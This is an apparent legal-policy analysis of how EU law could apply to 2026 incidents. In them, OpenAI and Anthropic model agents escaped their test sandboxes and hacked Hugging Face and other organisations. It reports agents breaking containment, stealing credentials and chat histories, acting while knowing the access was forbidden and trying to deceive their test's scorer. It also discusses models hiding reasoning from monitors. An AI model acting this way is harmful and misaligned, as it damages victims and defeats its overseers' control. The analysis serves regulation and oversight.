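The Commission has a better argument under the duties that cover a model's development. It told Soares in September that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

This position comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that, under the guidelines, any development the provider does after that run is part of the same model's lifecycle and does not create a new model.

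The Act offers some support for covering these incidents. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development, and under recital 110 systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can also begin before training ends.

The Code of Practice is more explicit. Pistillo points to the signatories' commitment to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

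The anonymous official's promise not to enforce the Act "in the testing phase" seems to contradict the Commission's statement to Soares, unless the Commission believes the duties apply during tests but will enforce them only when a test causes harm outside the company.

It is harder to explain how these duties fit with the research exemption. Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally from the question of what the provider of a covered model must do before releasing it. The lifecycle duties resolve only the second question.

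ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* shows how the two sets of rules can work together. The recital excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before release. It adds that the provider must still comply if it later places the model on the market.

On this reading, the Act applies to a model once the provider releases it, and the provider must then be able to show that it dealt with the risks of developing the model. A company that sold a model could not refuse to explain how it had tested it, but a company that never released its model would not have to give the AI Office that explanation.

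The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so OpenAI and Anthropic can use them to predict its position, but a court could interpret the Act differently.

### When internal use counts as placing on the market

Recital 97 offers a way to cover some models that nobody outside the company can buy. The argument has four steps:

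1. A model becomes part of an AI system when its developer adds components such as a user interface. An agent, which combines a model with tools, is such a system.
2. If the provider puts its own system into service, the recital treats the model inside it as a model on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.
3. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
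4. Models with systemic risk cannot benefit from this exception, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

Pistillo finds this the most persuasive basis for covering internal models. Without it, he argues, the Act could apply to an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on the company's most capable model. That would be odd, because the Act's strictest model rules apply only to the most advanced models.

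He also considers a broader interpretation, in which any use of a model within the provider's own business places it on the market. He is less sure of this because it would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower and includes internal processes only if they are essential for a product or service or affect the rights of people in the EU.

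The four-step argument applies only if the provider uses the system in the EU, for example by giving it to staff in an EU office. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The provider must also have put the model to use, since testing alone falls under the research exemption.

Article 3(63) excludes models in pre-market research from the definition of a general-purpose model, so they cannot be general-purpose models with systemic risk. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, but this does not extend to models outside the definition. Pistillo also cites decisions of the Court of Justice under which a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

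It therefore matters whether a company is testing a model or working with it. Engineers who measure how well a new model can hack are testing it, but if they use the same model to write code for their next product, they are using it as a tool. Under recital 25, the Act still covers AI systems that serve as research tools unless their only purpose is science.

AI companies often use new models in their own work before releasing them. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's safety reports, in which the company describes deploying several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use during late training and using versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release. Both models were involved in Anthropic's incidents. If employees in the EU worked with them, Anthropic may have brought the models under the Act before selling them.

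### A failed risk assessment as the breach

Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. On this theory, the company would have breached the Act by failing to foresee and reduce the danger, and the hack would be evidence of that failure.

This would make the Commission's task easier, because it would not need to argue that an escape places a model on the market or that the hack meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. It could focus on decisions people at the company made, such as OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July after agents had taken administrator control of a server.

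The Commission would still have to show that the risk was systemic at EU level. It could argue that agents able to break into one large platform could break into others, including European ones. This argument seems plausible for the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, but is less obvious for Anthropic's cases, in which single agents attacked a few organisations.

The theory also faces the problem of scope. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks. If the research exemption covers a model, Article 55 did not require the company to assess that model's risks, however careless the company was.

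### GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale

Even on Scannell's reading, the exemption should not cover GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) applies to testing "prior to" placing a model on the market, and OpenAI had already released Sol in Europe when its agents took part in the attack in July.

Article 55 concerns the model itself, and the filters that OpenAI switched off for its testing are software around the model. This weakens OpenAI's best reply, which is that without the filters it was testing a different product from the one customers use. The Code of Practice also treats the versions with and without filters as one model for managing systemic risk.

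OpenAI could also argue that the test was research for future models, which are not yet on the market. That argument would be more convincing if the test had not included Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

A case about Sol would still cover only part of the attack, since Sol accounted for only about 5% of the attacking agents. OpenAI would have good reason to stress that small share, because the gravity of the breach affects the size of a fine.

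The prototype's actions could serve as evidence even if the Act did not cover the prototype. The prototype and Sol ran in the same test environment, and the earlier warnings were about that environment's weaknesses. The AI Office could ask for the prototype's records to establish what OpenAI knew when it let Sol run there.

### The models that were not on sale

OpenAI's prototype is the hardest model for the Commission to bring under the Act. The Act did not apply to it on the narrow reading, because OpenAI was testing it and never placed it on the market, but either of two facts could make the Act apply on the broad reading.

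If the prototype shared a pre-training run with a model on sale, the Commission could call it a version of a model that the Act already covered, because the guidelines treat the provider's later development work as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI has said that the prototype belonged to a family of models, but it is not publicly known whether any commercial model came from the same run.

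The other is that OpenAI used the prototype for work in the EU besides testing it. OpenAI announced that it had ended all "use" and training of the prototype on 25 July, but "use" may refer only to tests.

Anthropic's cases mostly fall between these two examples. It has since released Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the finished version of Opus 4.6. The exemption probably applied if it had not yet released them when the incidents took place. Once it released them, it needed an adequate assessment of their risks. Anthropic did not notice the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 until August, so the Commission could ask whether an adequate assessment would have included reading the test records before release.

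| Model | Narrow reading: the Act applies only from release | Broad reading: lifecycle and internal use also count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Covered, since it was already on sale | Covered |
| OpenAI's prototype | Not covered | Covered if it shared a pre-training run with a model on sale, or if OpenAI used it for work in the EU |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Not covered during tests before release | Covered after release, including how Anthropic had handled the risks of development |
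| Anthropic's internal research model | Not covered | Covered on the same conditions as OpenAI's prototype |

The Commission's strongest measures would do little against a model like the prototype. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a market restriction can say it has shut the model down and is using another. He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, and clarifying what measures regulators could demand, such as limits on internet access until a safety problem is solved.

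Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, is more confident about the AI Office's powers. But when he listed them for Soares, he spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which would not cover a prototype.

### Conduct before 2 August 2026

Even if OpenAI broke the Act in July, the Commission may be unable to fine it for that. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the duties for model providers applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which contains the fines, did not apply until 2 August 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* also notes that the rules that took effect in 2025 did not include the fines for these providers. When EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they kept this exception in *Article 113*.

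Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents on 13 July, 20 days before Article 101 began to apply. OpenAI had duties under the Act during the attack, but the Act did not yet provide a fine for breaking them.

Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing people for an act that was not an offence when they committed it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. EU courts have applied the same principle to fines in competition cases, so OpenAI and Anthropic could probably invoke it against a fine under the AI Act.

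The Commission could reply that the conduct was already unlawful and that the companies had known since 2024 that fines were coming. It could also argue that the delay affected only when it could begin to act, not which conduct it could punish. That reply is weaker because legislators postponed the article that creates the fine as well as the Commission's investigative powers.

The Commission's promises make it even harder to impose a fine for conduct in July. The Commission said in its FAQ that if signatories of the Code of Practice did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith during the first year. It would enforce "full compliance" from 2 August 2026. The first-year leniency was probably meant for companies still building their procedures, and it does not clearly excuse a company that continued a test after repeated warnings. OpenAI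 could still argue that it had relied on the promise.

If a company was still breaking a duty after 2 August, a fine for the period after that date would not be retroactive. The safest course for the Commission would be to fine only that later conduct and use the earlier events as evidence of what the company knew.

How much continued depends on the duty:

- **Containing the tests.** OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The failures best known to the public therefore seem to have ended before fines became available.
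- **Assessing risks.** This duty continues while a model is on the market. Until 9 September, Anthropic publicly maintained that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. If its formal risk assessment of a model on sale relied on the same view, the assessment was mistaken for more than five weeks after Article 101 began to apply. A mistaken assessment is not necessarily an inadequate one, but the Commission could examine how Anthropic had reached it.
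- **Reporting serious incidents.** The 15-day deadlines for the attack on Hugging Face and for Anthropic's first three cases would have expired on 4 and 8 August, after fines became available. A missing report would therefore be easier to fine than the break-in, provided that the case was a serious incident.

The date does not prevent the AI Office from asking about July, and a misleading answer would be a new breach.

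### Which arguments hold

Scannell is probably right about OpenAI's prototype, at least on the facts known so far, and wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption ends for each model when its provider places it on the market, so it does not cover every test a company runs.

The Commission's lifecycle argument holds for models that reach the market, but it does not establish that the Act covers models that never do. Recital 97 can bring some of these unreleased models under the Act, but only if the company used them in the EU. The arguments from real-world testing and from the effect on the EU market are the weakest, because each gives a term a broader meaning than it has in the Act.

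The Commission's safest case would therefore concern OpenAI's assessment of Sol's risks and any shortcomings in that assessment that continued after 2 August. The Commission could bring this case without settling the status of unreleased models. But the case would leave out the prototype's actions, which made up most of the attack.

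## Other EU laws that could apply to the attacks

The AI Act may not cover the prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, but the EU also has laws on stolen data, hacking and defective products. Most of these apply whether or not a model is on the market. These laws are weak here because the reporting duties fall mainly on the victim of an attack, and the law that punishes attackers requires intent. No European authority is publicly known to have used any of them against OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins.

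| Law | Whom it binds | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | For failing to notify: €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | A significant security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations |
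| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of hardware and software | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days or one month | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, but only from December 2027 |
| Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems | People and companies, through national criminal law | Intentional hacking | None | Prison for people; fines and possibly closure for companies |
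| New Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | A defective product that harms a person, private property or private data | Victims generally have three years to sue | Compensation, with no fine |

### Data protection

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation must notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, though it can supply missing facts later. If the breach puts people at high risk, the organisation must also tell those people. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the definition of a breach includes accidents and has never required a human attacker.

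Hugging Face had this duty for the data on its servers. The company is American, but it has an office in Paris and users across Europe, so the GDPR probably applies to at least some of that data. It is less certain that the agents reached personal data. The search records they read would count as personal data only if someone could link them to a person, for example through an account name. Employees' data counts too, and the agents had collected credentials for the staff messaging system.

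If Hugging Face knew of a personal data breach when it locked the agents out on 13 July, its notice to a data protection authority was due on 16 July, the day it published its first account. That account mentions law enforcement but no data protection authority. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that the company said it had informed data protection agencies after a breach in 2024. Hugging Face may have notified an authority later in July, or it may have concluded that the breach put nobody at risk.

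The breach by Claude Opus 4.7 is much clearer, because the model took users' email addresses and chat histories. If the GDPR covered the victim, it had to notify an authority. The organisations that Anthropic reached on 27 July had not noticed the intrusions, so their 72 hours to notify would have begun with Anthropic's message and ended on 30 July.

The GDPR might also apply to the developers directly, since collecting someone's chat history requires a legal basis, and Anthropic would struggle to name one. The maximum fine for that kind of breach is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 4% of 2025 revenue would be about $523 million, more than the maximum under the AI Act.

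A GDPR case against Anthropic would face two obstacles. First, the GDPR holds a company responsible if it decides why and how personal data is used, and nobody at Anthropic decided to collect these chats. An authority could answer that Anthropic chose the agent's goal and ran the test. Second, the authority would have to connect the test to the EU through either the company's European offices or the services it offers to people there, and both links are weak for a hacking exercise run in the United States.

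An authority could more easily examine the victim. HSF Kramer notes that the attacked organisation faces the usual scrutiny of its own security, whoever the attacker was. An authority could ask Hugging Face, for example, why a malicious dataset could run code on its servers.

EU legislators may soon relax the duty to notify. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notices only for high-risk breaches. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. This bill is separate from the AI Act amendments of July. The 72-hour rule still applied in early December.

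### Network security

NIS2, formally Directive (EU) 2022/2555, covers sectors such as energy, health care and digital infrastructure. A covered organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. As HSF Kramer points out, these deadlines apply even if the attack affected no personal data.

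Hugging Face may fall under NIS2 as a cloud computing provider because it hosts applications and rents out computing power, but no authority has said publicly whether it does. A 2024 Commission regulation defines significant incidents for such providers. The criteria include the theft of trade secrets and a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. The agents copied private source code, so the attack would probably qualify if that code contained trade secrets. If the company became aware of the attack on 13 July, it would have had to send the early warning by the next day.

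Applying the same test to Anthropic's victims would require knowing who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no duty under NIS2 to report an attack on someone else's systems.

NIS2 also depends on national legislation, which member states had to pass by 17 October 2024. In July 2026, Virkkunen was still urging them to implement the directive (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). A victim's duties could therefore vary with the country that has jurisdiction over it.

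### Exploited software flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for products such as routers and software. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

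This duty could have applied to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, the package server that OpenAI's agents broke through. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports that JFrog credited OpenAI's models with finding nine unknown flaws and had patched all of them by late July. The reporting duty began about six weeks later and is not retroactive, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

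If the same thing happened now, JFrog would have to decide whether the flaw was "actively exploited". The Act requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" used the flaw without the system owner's permission. OpenAI had not permitted its agents to break out, but an agent taking OpenAI's own test is not obviously a malicious actor. The Act's recitals also exempt flaws that people find through good-faith testing.

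That exemption suits a researcher who finds and reports a flaw much better than it suits agents that used one to reach the internet and attack another company. Other Artifactory customers were exposed to the same flaw whatever the agents' motives, so reporting it would serve the law's purpose.

A manufacturer that failed to report would currently face no fine under the Act, because the article on penalties does not apply until December 2027. The AI Act had a similar gap until August 2026.

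### Criminal law and the question of intent

Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise several kinds of hacking, including bypassing a computer system's security to gain access without permission. The maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison for the basic offences, except in minor cases, and at least five years for some attacks that cause serious damage. A member state has jurisdiction if the attacked system is on its territory, even if the attacker is elsewhere. OpenAI's agents harvested credentials in four cloud regions, so jurisdiction could depend on where the servers in those regions are located.

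The directive's offences require intent but not malice. A person who knowingly enters someone else's system without permission can commit an offence out of curiosity. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but the absence of malice would not by itself rule out an offence.

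The difficulty is finding a person who intended the access. The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them knew the attack was forbidden, but a court cannot convict an agent because it is not a legal person. OpenAI's staff could be convicted, but they did not know about the attack while it was happening.

Some countries define intent broadly. German law, for example, can treat a result as intended if someone foresaw it as possible and accepted it. A prosecutor could point to OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July despite the earlier warnings. But the staff had first blocked the flaws they knew of. This suggests that they expected to prevent another escape, which looks more like carelessness than acceptance.

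The directive can also make a company liable if poor supervision by its leaders allowed a person under its authority to commit the offence for the company's benefit. This condition is stricter than ITPro's *New EU rules on industrial espionage issued* suggests when it describes possible closure for companies that "engage in or fail to prevent" hacking of rivals. OpenAI's agents were not persons, and it is hard to see how OpenAI benefited from agents trying to deceive the scorer of its own test.

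The same problem exists outside the EU. HSF Kramer writes that the UK's Computer Misuse Act does not expressly address an AI agent that attacks when its operator did not intend it to. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a US prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. He thinks a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed.

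Member states may adopt stricter laws than the directive requires, and a national offence that covers recklessness would be easier to apply to the attacks. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but did not say in which country.

### Compensation for victims

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, but only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so it does not cover the summer's attacks.

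Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because only individuals can. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Copying data does not destroy or corrupt it, so most of what the agents did would not count.

The new rules could fit a future case better. If an agent running a commercial model wiped a family's photo collection in 2027, the family would not have to prove that the developer had been negligent, and a court could order the developer to disclose evidence. A model released before December 2026 could also come under the rules if an update had substantially changed it. The developer could still object that the copy in its test was never on the market, and that defence would be stronger still for a prototype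 like OpenAI's.

The EU had planned a second law for claims based on fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier in some cases to prove that a company's carelessness had led to harm from an AI system. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

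The proposal might have helped victims who cannot tell why an AI system harmed them. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because OpenAI has already explained how its agents carried out the attack. The main dispute would be whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and a European court would still decide that under national law.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that some people want developers to be liable whenever an agent escapes and causes damage, while others would ask whether the developer was negligent. Under a negligence test, the warnings in May, June and early July would weaken OpenAI's defense. Calo expects later victims to have stronger cases, because developers can no longer claim that such an attack was unforeseeable.

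Delangue said after Anthropic's July disclosure that Hugging Face would not take legal action "at this time". People whose personal data an agent exposed might also claim compensation under the GDPR, but it is similarly uncertain whether that law covers the developer.

### The Commission's plan on cybersecurity and AI

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 7 July, two weeks before OpenAI admitted the attack. It mostly addresses Europe's dependence on foreign models and the misuse of AI by criminals. It relies on existing laws to deal with incidents and adds no reporting duty.

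Some of its measures could still help with attacks like the summer's. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is to issue guidance on AI-powered attacks and explore ways for AI companies to share threat information. In July, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure to connect the attack to its own agents. A channel for exchanging technical traces might have shortened that delay.

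The plan also calls for faster repair of software flaws and for ENISA to prepare the EU's vulnerability database and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform to handle more discoveries. For example, OpenAI's models found nine flaws in a single product, Artifactory.

The plan's measures on testing are more closely related to the cause of the break-ins. The Commission intends to propose criteria for the outside evaluators that companies use under the Code of Practice, and to support an EU centre for evaluating models from 2027. The plan mentions only qualifications and better evaluation methods, but the criteria could also require evaluators to check for open internet connections, the precaution that Anthropic and Irregular missed.

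By the end of 2026, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also supposed to build a platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can test AI for cyber defence. It will include simulated networks that must not affect real systems. Participants will bring their own tools and remain responsible for their testing methods, so the organisers will need to check for themselves that the platform is isolated.

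## The replies and the preparation of formal proceedings, November and December 2026

In autumn 2026 the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list every time one of their models had escaped. The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in a short account of its Scientific Panel's meeting. Both companies had replied by 4 December, when Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against them.

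### Questions about the break-ins themselves

The Commission's November account shows that OpenAI and Anthropic received questions about their own incidents. When dpa-AFX first named the two companies on 9 October, it was unclear whether they had received anything beyond the general August letters. The panel contributed some of the questions after its special meeting on 9 October, so the AI Office must have finished at least part of its list after that date.

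According to the Commission, the companies had to explain:

- all instances in which their models breached containment;
- whether the incidents affected the EU;
- what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

Maximilian Henning described almost the same questions in an article for the news site Rapporteur, citing a Commission spokesperson. Uuk (2026) summarises the article in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* and mentions that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models (the most advanced ones) are becoming technically harder to monitor.

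Henning's article appeared no later than 24 November, the date of Uuk's newsletter. The newsletter comes out every two weeks, so the article probably dates from the middle of the month. The questions may be older, since Bloomberg's sources dated the requests about the breaches to October.

The simplest explanation is that the office sent one set of questions in October, after the panel's meeting, and Rapporteur reported it some weeks later. But Henning wrote that the Commission had requested "additional" information, which could also mean that it sent another letter in November.

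### What a full answer would have to contain

The AI Act does not define "breach of containment". The term covers more than "serious incident", because a model can leave its test environment without harming anyone. The companies therefore had to describe events they probably had no duty to report, such as the first time OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May.

It is unclear what counts as a breach. Anthropic's models went through a connection that was open by mistake, so they had no barrier to break. The Commission seems to count these cases anyway, since it calls the events at both companies loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI could treat the attack on Hugging Face as one breach or several hundred, depending on whether it counts escapes or agents. Unless the office specified how to count, the two companies' totals may not be comparable.

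A company could also honestly report a total that is too low. Anthropic's first review missed the January case, and outside researchers discovered the takeover of the German wiki. A company that searches its records thoroughly may report more breaches than one that does only a cursory search. To interpret the totals, the AI Office would need to know which records each company searched and how.

If the wiki's operator is in Germany, the wiki incident is the clearest publicly known case of OpenAI's agents interfering with something in the EU, although they stole nothing. *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, a September AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying, "We have seen many losses of control recently." The Next Web pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the Commission had publicly addressed whether the wiki agents, like the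 prototype, might fall outside Article 55 because their model was unreleased.

Anthropic has not publicly named the victims or their countries, so its reply may have given the Commission the first firm evidence of whether any are European. A European victim would make it easier to show that the risk was systemic at EU level.

The question about changes is awkward for both companies. If a company describes an overhaul of its risk assessment, it also shows what the old one lacked. If it reports few changes, it must explain why an assessment that failed to prevent the break-ins was still good enough.

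EU courts have held in competition cases that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. If the same principle applies here, the companies have to say what they changed and when, but not whether the earlier practice was illegal. The dates could be the most useful part of the replies, since the Commission may be unable to fine conduct from before 2 August. For example, if a company corrected a weakness in its risk assessment only at the end of August, the weakness lasted about four weeks after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

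The question about monitoring concerns future models more than the summer's incidents. If a newer model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, or writes reasoning that does not match its actions, monitoring software has less reliable evidence to use. The panel had discussed this problem on 9 October, so the question may have come from its members.

The answer affects how much protection the companies' other promises offer. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on better monitoring to prevent another break-in, and part of OpenAI's new system reads the models' written reasoning. If each generation of models is harder to monitor, controls that would have stopped the July attack may not stop a later one.

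### What is known about the replies

According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies from both companies. The Commission and the companies have not published the replies, and neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

The replies probably overlap with the long accounts both companies published in August and September. The AI Office can also ask for material those accounts leave out, such as the victims' names or the passages OpenAI had redacted from the outside investigators' analysis.

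The spokesperson did not say in the statement whether the Commission considers the answers complete. If the Commission considers them incomplete, it can send further questions without opening a case.

### Bloomberg's report of 4 December

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Gian Volpicelli reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, but that the decision could slip to January.

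Reuters carried a shorter version of Bloomberg's report, which the Greek news site Newpost published that evening. Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to begin proceedings "as early as this month" and does not mention January, so readers could have thought a December opening more certain than Bloomberg had reported. Stanciuc's article of 6 December includes both dates. Both it and the Reuters item rely on Bloomberg, so neither independently confirms the plan.

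Bloomberg's sources seem well informed. They said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU, which matches the Commission's account. This is only modest support, because the Commission had published that account nine days earlier. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the plan, and described only what the Commission had done so far.

The Commission can prepare a case while it is still reading the replies, since the rules set no particular level of suspicion for opening one. But the timetable would be tight. In the eight weeks between the panel's special meeting and Bloomberg's report, the office had to finish its questions, the companies had to answer them, and officials had to begin assessing the answers. The Commission also normally closes its offices from Christmas Eve until after New Year, which left fewer than three working weeks for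 a December opening.

A delay until January would make almost no legal difference. The maximum fine depends on the company's revenue in the year before the fine, not the year before the case opens, and the deadline for imposing a fine would move by about a month.

### The open letter to EU leaders

The AI policy and safety organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules for advanced models. According to Uuk, the letter's supporters include the members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes Uuk's newsletter.

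The signatories argue that systemic risk changed sharply in 2026. They say the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, acquired dangerous hacking abilities, and that AI systems attacked European computer systems after their developers lost control. The summer's incidents support the first claim well, but the second is harder to check. The German wiki may be one example, but the Commission was still asking the companies about European victims in the autumn.

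The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market. Under the Act, the Commission does not have to take these steps in order, so it could open proceedings without first evaluating a model.

Their second demand is for the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers tell it, for example about their use of computing power and evaluation results. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The computing threshold for systemic risk, for instance, relies on the developer's own calculation of how much computation its training took. The AI Office would need records of how many chips the developer used, how fast they ran and for how long to check that figure. It would have to repeat an evaluation with the same access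 and the same safeguards switched off to check the result.

This would take skilled people, and Pisonero Hernández put the office's AI safety unit at just over 40 staff in June. The office could check some of the answers about the summer's incidents more easily by asking Hugging Face for its reconstruction of the attack and comparing it with OpenAI's reply. Anthropic's cases are harder to check this way because the victims the company could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

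The signatories also want the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to watch for dangers to the world's financial system. The signatories argue that their proposals would also benefit European companies.

They addressed the letter to the European Council, which consists mainly of the heads of state or government of the member countries. The European Council sets the EU's political direction but does not enforce the AI Act, so it cannot order the Commission to open a case. Its members can help with funding, since national governments negotiate the EU budget, and with political support if the United States retaliates.

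### The push for a global agreement

The Commission was also trying to revive talks on a worldwide AI agreement. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report by Barbara Moens and Henry Foy, EU officials hoped that a weakened President Trump and a backlash against large technology companies would make an agreement more likely.

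Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress was a chance to discuss global AI rules but would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argued that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

Trump remains the main obstacle after the election. Congress can pass AI laws for the United States, but the president negotiates international agreements, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. The Financial Times reports that the EU has so far failed to persuade him.

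These talks give the Commission reasons both to wait and to open proceedings. A case against two leading American companies could provoke new tariff threats from the White House. But Virkkunen's argument for a global agreement relies on the danger of incidents like these, and she would find it harder to make if the EU did not use the law it already has. There is no public evidence that either consideration has influenced the timing.

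### The November meetings

Three bodies that advise the Commission on the AI Act met in November. None of them decides whether to open a case.

The AI Act Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, met on 16 November. At the meeting, the AI Office described its enforcement work and reviewed recent developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research. The forum elected two co-chairs for two-year terms. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents commercial views, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology represents non-commercial ones. Lázaro Cabrera had warned in October against enforcement that responds to news coverage and neglects fundamental rights, and she can now make that argument to the office regularly.

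The AI Board, made up of the member states' representatives, met two days later and is not expected to meet again until early March 2027. The AI Office must consult the board before testing a model itself, so if it wanted to do that before March, it would probably have to consult the board in writing or at an extra meeting.

At the Scientific Panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it needed scientific advice. The members then discussed the scope of their first work on loss of control, cyber risk, evaluations, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel was still planning much of its work almost six months after the Commission announced its members, but it had already contributed questions to the requests.

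### What proceedings would change for the companies

Opening proceedings would change little in the companies' formal position until the Commission sends its preliminary findings.

| | Requests only, as on 6 December | Proceedings open | Preliminary findings sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer requests? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it keep selling its models in the EU? | Yes, unless the Commission restricts them | Yes, unless the Commission restricts them | Yes, unless the Commission restricts them |
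| Can it ask to see the Commission's file? | No | No | Yes, with limits |
| Can the Commission fine it? | No | No | Yes, after the company has had at least 21 days to reply |

Because the Commission would now be considering a fine, the companies would probably have outside lawyers check every answer, and their staff might speak less freely in informal talks. This would be a drawback for the AI Office, which prefers such talks.

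The companies would also have to keep their answers consistent with what they tell American authorities. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded safety documents from both, and OpenAI faces a lawsuit in California over its agents. An admission in one case could turn up in another. Anthropic, which has filed a prospectus for a stock market listing, would probably have to tell investors about the proceedings.

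The Commission would need to prove its case against each company separately, and the research exemption gives both an obvious defence. Either company could also try to end its case early by offering to make its announced controls binding, which would add little burden. The Commission would have to decide whether that was enough or it also wanted a ruling on how far the Act covers testing.

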